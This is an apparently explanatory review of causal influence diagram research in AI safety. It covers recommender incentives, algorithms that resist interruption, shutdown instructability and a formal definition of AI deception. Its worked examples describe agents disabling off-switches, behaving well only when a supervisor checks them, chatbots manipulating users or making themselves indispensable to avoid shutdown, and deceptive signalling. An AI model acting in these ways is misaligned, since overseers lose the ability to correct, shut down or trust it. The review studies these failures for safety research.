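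Experiments on behaviour face the same problem. Ward and colleagues say their test assumes that the observers and the agent represent the environment in the same way, which may not have been true in the C-4 conversation. Friedl and colleagues likewise assume that the developers and the agent share all their variables and agree on what every question refers to. They acknowledge that without this assumption it may be difficult even to define an honest answer, since a question might concern something that isn't in the agent's model. Their impossibility theorem therefore holds even when this problem is absent. They suggest that future work could use diagrams in which each agent has its own model of the situation.

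A human and an agent can have the same raw data without sharing the same concepts. In another example, a drone sends its operator the distance measurements from its laser scanner. The operator can see all the numbers but cannot interpret them, while the drone uses them to estimate the size and shape of the objects around it.

### Comparisons across hypothetical worlds

Even a correct causal model with familiar variables may not be enough to measure the strength of a control incentive, because the measurement combines two situations that can never occur together. Carey points out that Richens and Everitt's theorem shows only that agents have models of interventions, which predict what happens in one situation at a time. He sees less reason to expect an agent to be able to answer questions that combine two such situations.

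The recommender example shows what may be missing. Ten per cent of users are polarised whichever posts they see. Suppose two versions of the recommender have causal models that predict the same result for every experiment on posts and opinions. In the first model, the ten per cent click as often as anyone else would with the same opinions. In the second, a trait that the diagram leaves out makes them more likely to click than others, and makes users who are polarised only by polarising posts slightly less likely to click, so all the averages stay the same.

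In both versions, polarising posts bring 0.66 clicks per user. If users instead had the opinions that balanced posts would have given them, the first version predicts 0.485 clicks from polarising posts, and the second can predict 0.46. The effect on opinions therefore accounts for 0.175 clicks in the first version and 0.20 in the second. An investigator could not discover this difference from the recommender's choices between interventions, because both versions predict the same result for each intervention.

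Fairness raises a similar problem. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an agent believes that a person would have fared equally well under its decision if the person had belonged to another group. They prove that any behaviour is consistent with this belief, so observers cannot conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair.

### Tests on frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in 2023, but researchers have tested several of the steps needed to elicit and use a causal model only on much simpler systems:

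| Step | What researchers did | System |
|---|---|---|
| Recover a causal model from choices | Richens and Everitt recovered the graph and its probabilities | Simulated agents in random environments with two hidden variables |
| Detect what a system intends | Ward and colleagues fixed outcomes and looked for changes in behaviour | GPT-4, in a few conversations |
| Find a world model inside a network | Li and colleagues found a representation of the board | A network trained on Othello moves |
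| Train a system to ignore an effect | Farquhar and colleagues slowed the drift in users' preferences | Small networks in a simulated recommender |

None of these studies took the model produced in one step and used it in the next. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, took their forecasts of users' preferences from the rules of the simulation rather than from what the networks had learned. An elicited model would contain errors, and in the recommender example, an error of 0.02 in one click probability was enough to make the recommender choose the wrong posts under a path-specific objective.

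## Can better understanding of incentives help when no diagram is applied?

Researchers cannot yet read out the causal model of a frontier system, and designers often know too little about a system's surroundings to map them well. The diagrams might still make AI safer by changing how people think about systems for which nobody has drawn one. This argument has three steps, and each needs its own evidence:

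1. Working with diagrams gives researchers sharper concepts. The evidence would be a distinction or result that people had missed, or got wrong, when they reasoned without diagrams.
2. Sharper concepts show people why a design is risky. The evidence would be that people who know the concepts foresee failures more often than equally skilled people who don't.
3. Designers and auditors then choose better. The evidence would be a decision that somebody changed for this reason, and a sign that the change made a system safer.

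To test whether the concepts help people foresee failures, experimenters could teach one group of engineers about incentives, then give that group and an untaught group the same training plans, some with a hidden flaw. The evidence so far comes from worked examples, and most of it is about whether the concepts became more precise.

### Which algorithms resist interruption

The case with the most experimental support concerns agents that a person can interrupt or override. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) predicted which learning algorithms would lead agents to resist this, then trained agents with four of the algorithms to check.

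In an ordinary Markov decision process, the action the agent chooses is always the one that happens. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. It can represent a supervisor who stops the agent, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, or a damaged motor. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy and intervenes if she finds something wrong.

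An agent can get around such interventions by changing the world, for example by disabling its off-switch. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adjust its policy so that it doesn't trigger the intervention, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. In their diagram, the node P_A can affect reward both through the agent's choice of policy and by another path. The diagram admits the policy incentive if the two paths meet at an action, before any state, and the state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

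Each algorithm's update rule shows which of these incentives it can have. For Q-learning, the rule is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of an action and γ is a discount on later rewards. P_A does not appear, so Q-learning learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, and has neither incentive.

SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of a particular next action. If this is the action the policy would have chosen ("virtual" SARSA), the algorithm learns the same policy as Q-learning. If it is the action that actually happened ("empirical" SARSA), the algorithm accounts for future interventions but not for an intervention on its present action, so it can have only the state incentive. Evolution strategies, a kind of black-box optimisation, can have both incentives.

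Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small worlds. In one, the agent can disable its off-switch on the way to a goal. In another, it can drink whisky for a small reward, which makes many of its later actions random. They designed the third to represent imperfect oversight. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real task, but gets the other one a tenth of the time. The agent's reward for completing the task is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, she aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

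| Algorithm | Disables off-switch? | Drinks whisky? | Behaviour under oversight | Average reward implied by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | No | Yes | Chooses the real task and tries to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor aborts it | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Chooses the real task, behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | 2.7 |

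An honest agent would average 1.8. The four algorithms behaved in these ways under oversight in all 100 training runs. According to Langlois and Everitt, the agents with the lowest reward are arguably the most preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

The algorithms that ignore interventions leave the off-switch alone, but they also fail to avoid the whisky. Designers can get the desired behavior in both cases by choosing what the algorithm treats as an intervention. If they train Q-learning on the action it chose before the whisky interfered, the algorithm treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky.

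Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already shown in 2016, without these diagrams, that Q-learning ignores interruptions and ordinary SARSA does not. In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues observed the same difference in experiments. They guessed that it depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as SARSA does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. That guess was wrong, because Virtual SARSA learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

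Langlois and Everitt corrected a mistake and covered a wider range of interventions and algorithms. But their proofs that the objectives of Q-learning and virtual SARSA ignore interventions are only a sentence or two long and rely on equations, so a careful researcher could have found the error without a diagram. The diagrams contributed the distinction between changing the world and changing the policy, and a way to see which of these an algorithm has an incentive to do. However, the full objective of empirical SARSA doesn't fit a diagram with one decision.

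A developer who expects to interrupt an agent could use this case as a reason to avoid evolution strategies. However, the convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so the developer of a large neural network would need further evidence. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains the analysis to a wider audience, but this doesn't show that anyone has used the analysis to choose an algorithm.

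### Safety proposals in one notation

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* drew about ten ways of building AI systems in one notation. Its diagrams for reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which both teach an agent what a person wants, have different arrows. In reward modelling, the person's preferences affect their feedback, which determines how the agent's results are scored. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's preferences determine the reward directly, and the agent sees what the person does but never sees the reward.

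These arrows show a difference in risk between the two methods. Under reward modelling, the agent's actions affect the feedback, which affects later rewards, so the agent might gain by influencing the feedback. Under the cooperative method, influencing the person cannot change what counts as a good result, though it may mislead the agent about this.

The paper also traces self-fulfilling prophecies to a path from a system's answer through the world to its reward. Suppose traders trust a system that predicts share prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company may go bankrupt, and the system then earns full reward for accuracy. Two designs that look very different both avoid this problem because they lack that path. A "counterfactual oracle" is rewarded for how accurate its answer would have been if nobody had read it, and an ordinary image classifier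 is trained on labels that don't depend on its answers.

Someone who has learned this pattern may recognise it elsewhere without drawing a diagram. The news app has a similar path, from recommendations through readers' opinions to clicks. This is the most plausible way for the diagrams to help indirectly, but the comparison was more useful for explaining remedies than for finding them. Armstrong proposed one of those remedies, counterfactual oracles, in 2017, before anyone used the diagrams in AI safety.

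The notation can also draw attention away from risks that it represents badly. According to the paper, problems caused by limited rationality, or by inputs designed to fool an imperfect system, are not prominent in the diagrams. Eric Drexler's proposal to build many narrow AI services instead of one general agent doesn't fit naturally either, because the diagrams show a collection of agents but not how the collection behaves as a whole.

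Some evidence suggests that a common notation helps researchers build on one another's work. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues listed three projects by other groups that had adopted the diagrams. One analysed whether agents with modest goals would have reason to escape from confinement, and the others studied how to design agents that cannot influence their own reward learning or are indifferent to human intervention. When a commenter sent the team two papers on policies that act along only some causal paths, a team member found one of the papers relevant to a project in a rather different context, which he called "the benefit of speaking the same language".

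### When shutdown is safe

An AI system can usually achieve more of its goal by staying switched on, so it may have reason to resist shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" system as one that, among other things, tolerates correction, does not manipulate its programmers, and preserves their ability to turn it off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) give an exact definition of a related property, shutdown instructability, for a single shutdown request.

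Their example is a chatbot that maximises the time people spend talking to it. The diagram contains the path D1 → H → D2 → S → U. The chatbot's first decision, D1, can affect whether the person asks it to shut down (H = 0). D2 is whether it complies, and S = 0 means that it has really shut down, along with any other agents it has created. U is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

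- Obedience: the system shuts down if the person requests it, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. A chatbot that opens a new window and carries on talking is not obedient.
- Vigilance: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. A chatbot can undermine vigilance by lying or withholding information.
- Caution: shutting the system down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. This excludes a chatbot that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

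Together, the conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. When continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well overall as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

Suppose a longer conversation gives half of a chatbot's users a utility of 1 and the other half −2, while shutdown gives everyone 0. If all three conditions hold and only dissatisfied users request shutdown, the average utility is 0.5. If the chatbot ignores their requests, or manipulates them into not asking, the average falls to −0.5. The average is also −0.5 if the chatbot has entangled itself in users' finances so that they would lose 3 from shutdown, because even a vigilant user would then rather lose 2 than 3.

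Carey and Everitt used their definition to address a question from an online discussion. Alex Turner had suggested that people want corrigible systems because such systems would not obstruct them if they changed their minds. Michael Dennis wondered whether corrigibility was the only way to get this benefit. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, after any change in the person's values and behaviour that doesn't make them less vigilant, the person would still do at least as well as if the system were shut down. This partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, because the condition doesn't require the policy to be cautious.

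They then examined earlier algorithms, and found that each needs strong assumptions to be shutdown instructable:

- Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward so that it neither seeks nor avoids a shutdown request. The agent might still create other agents that won't shut down.
- Causal indifference makes the agent prepare for a request without trying to influence it. The agent has no incentive to tell the person what they need to know.
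- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can produce an agent that ignores a request because it starts from wrong assumptions or thinks the person is mistaken.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm imposes the three conditions as constraints. But caution and vigilance depend on the person's true utility function, and they acknowledge that designers who knew this function could simply build a system to maximise it. They suggest that AI advisers could help people stay vigilant by debating a plan, and that penalties for large or irreversible effects could make a system more cautious. The guarantee holds only if the person is certain to be vigilant, which existing methods may not achieve.

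These results come without experiments, but the conditions give auditors specific questions to ask about any off-switch. They could ask whether it also stops copies of the system, whether the overseer knows enough to use it in time, and whether using it would do harm, as it might if the system ran an electricity network. Auditors don't need to draw a diagram to ask these questions, and they couldn't answer them from a diagram's arrows, because caution and vigilance depend on how good or bad the outcomes are.

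### A definition of deception

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and two colleagues used similar causal models to define deception by an AI system. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund restate and try out this definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). Under it, agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S does not believe it.

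All three parts refer to behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently if it had observed the statement to be false. Intention has the same meaning as in Ward's tests on GPT-4, so it depends on whether S would accept another policy if T's decision were guaranteed anyway.

Their first game has a signaller that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows which it is and either defends or retreats. Its opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

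In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. The signaller then averages 2.9, compared with 2.8 if it retreated when weak. A weak signaller therefore deceives the opponent. The opponent acts as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked had it seen that it was weak. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would rather retreat, so it intends to prevent the attack. (Because the signaller defends whatever its type, the definition gives it no belief about its own strength, but deception requires only that it not believe the false statement.)

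Sahbane and colleagues compared two remedies for deception. A path-specific objective removes the signaller's influence on the opponent during training. Shielding starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better policy that passes a test for deception in every possible situation. Training produced the honest policy with either remedy and the deceptive policy without one.

In a second game, the signaller tells another agent which of three numbers to bet on. The signaller can gain only by influencing the bet, and a tenth of the time it would gain more from a wrong bet. The path-specific objective removed the signaller's reason to send any useful message, so the agents learned nothing. Shielding produced the best honest policy. The definition is useful here because it distinguishes deceiving someone from informing them, while cutting the path prevents both.

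Sahbane and colleagues call their examples simplistic, since the best policies are easy to calculate by hand. They also hold the other agent's policy fixed, assume that a safe starting policy exists, and check every situation. Checking every situation could become impossible in a larger problem. Testing a language model this way would require deciding what counts as acting on a belief and finding out what the model would do under many changes, so the definition does not yet give auditors a practical test.

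### Causal chains in auditing

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* proposes a way to organise checks on advanced AI. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published it in November 2023. The framework starts from a system's effects on the world and works backwards through its behaviour to the causes of that behaviour, which include the system's capabilities and tendencies, its training, the security around it, and the institutions that developed it. Five kinds of audit examine different parts of this chain: system evaluations, security audits, deployment audits, audits of training design, and governance audits.

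One cause that Sharkey and colleagues emphasise is the set of "affordances" available to a system, meaning the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world. For example, a model that can browse the web still needs an internet connection to do so. They recommend an audit whenever developers propose to give a system more affordances. Such an audit might catch a mistake like the open connection that the engineers' diagram left out in the sealed test network example.

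But their framework is not an influence diagram, since the chain has no decision or utility nodes, and they apply no graphical criterion to it. They mention incentive analysis only as one method that a risk assessment before training "may employ". So although the proposal has the word "causal" in its title, it is weak evidence that the programme has influenced auditing.

At least one auditor has adopted the causal chain. Apollo Research, which invented it, uses it in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* as the basis of its account of how auditing reduces risk. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) cites the framework among recent work on safety audits, but that does not mean a standards body or regulator has adopted it. Neither document is evidence that auditors use incentive analysis.

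### Do the diagrams deserve the credit?

In 2024, Carey assessed his own contribution to the programme. He counts the clearer description of safety problems as a success, and notes that other researchers used the models as a starting point for work on unfairness and deception. He calls the use of incentive concepts in designing safe AI a "partial success". His examples include path-specific objectives, Ward's tests on language models, proposals for measuring manipulation, and the auditing framework. He concedes that few works have tried to put the theory into practice and that nobody knows how successful they will be.

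He therefore recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for applications. To get an AI system to explain its decisions, for example, researchers could first use response incentives to ask which observations would change an optimal decision. They would then need to know how strongly each observation affects the decision. They would also need to know whether the system can explain itself at all, which has little to do with incentives.

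Readers who find prose clearer than diagrams question whether the concepts needed diagrams at all. They have some support, since researchers found many of the remedies for reward tampering without diagrams, and the paper on MONA explained its method in words before presenting any diagram.

Everitt and colleagues' best answer is that causal analysis explains why an incentive arises. Experiments had shown that Q-learning tolerates interruption, but a designer couldn't tell from them what to expect from an untested algorithm, and Leike and colleagues' verbal explanation was wrong. With the causal explanation, the designer knows to check whether the algorithm's update rule accounts for the interruption. A diagram can help a researcher find such an explanation even if prose conveys it better.

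This answer makes a stronger case for causal reasoning than for the diagrams. Researchers settled the question about Q-learning by using update rules, and the guarantee about shutdown depends on interventions and expected utilities. Under Carey's advice, researchers would keep these methods and give up only the assumption that a graphical criterion should come first. Practical benefits would also be easier to detect, because researchers who start from a particular failure can check whether their analysis led anyone to prevent it.
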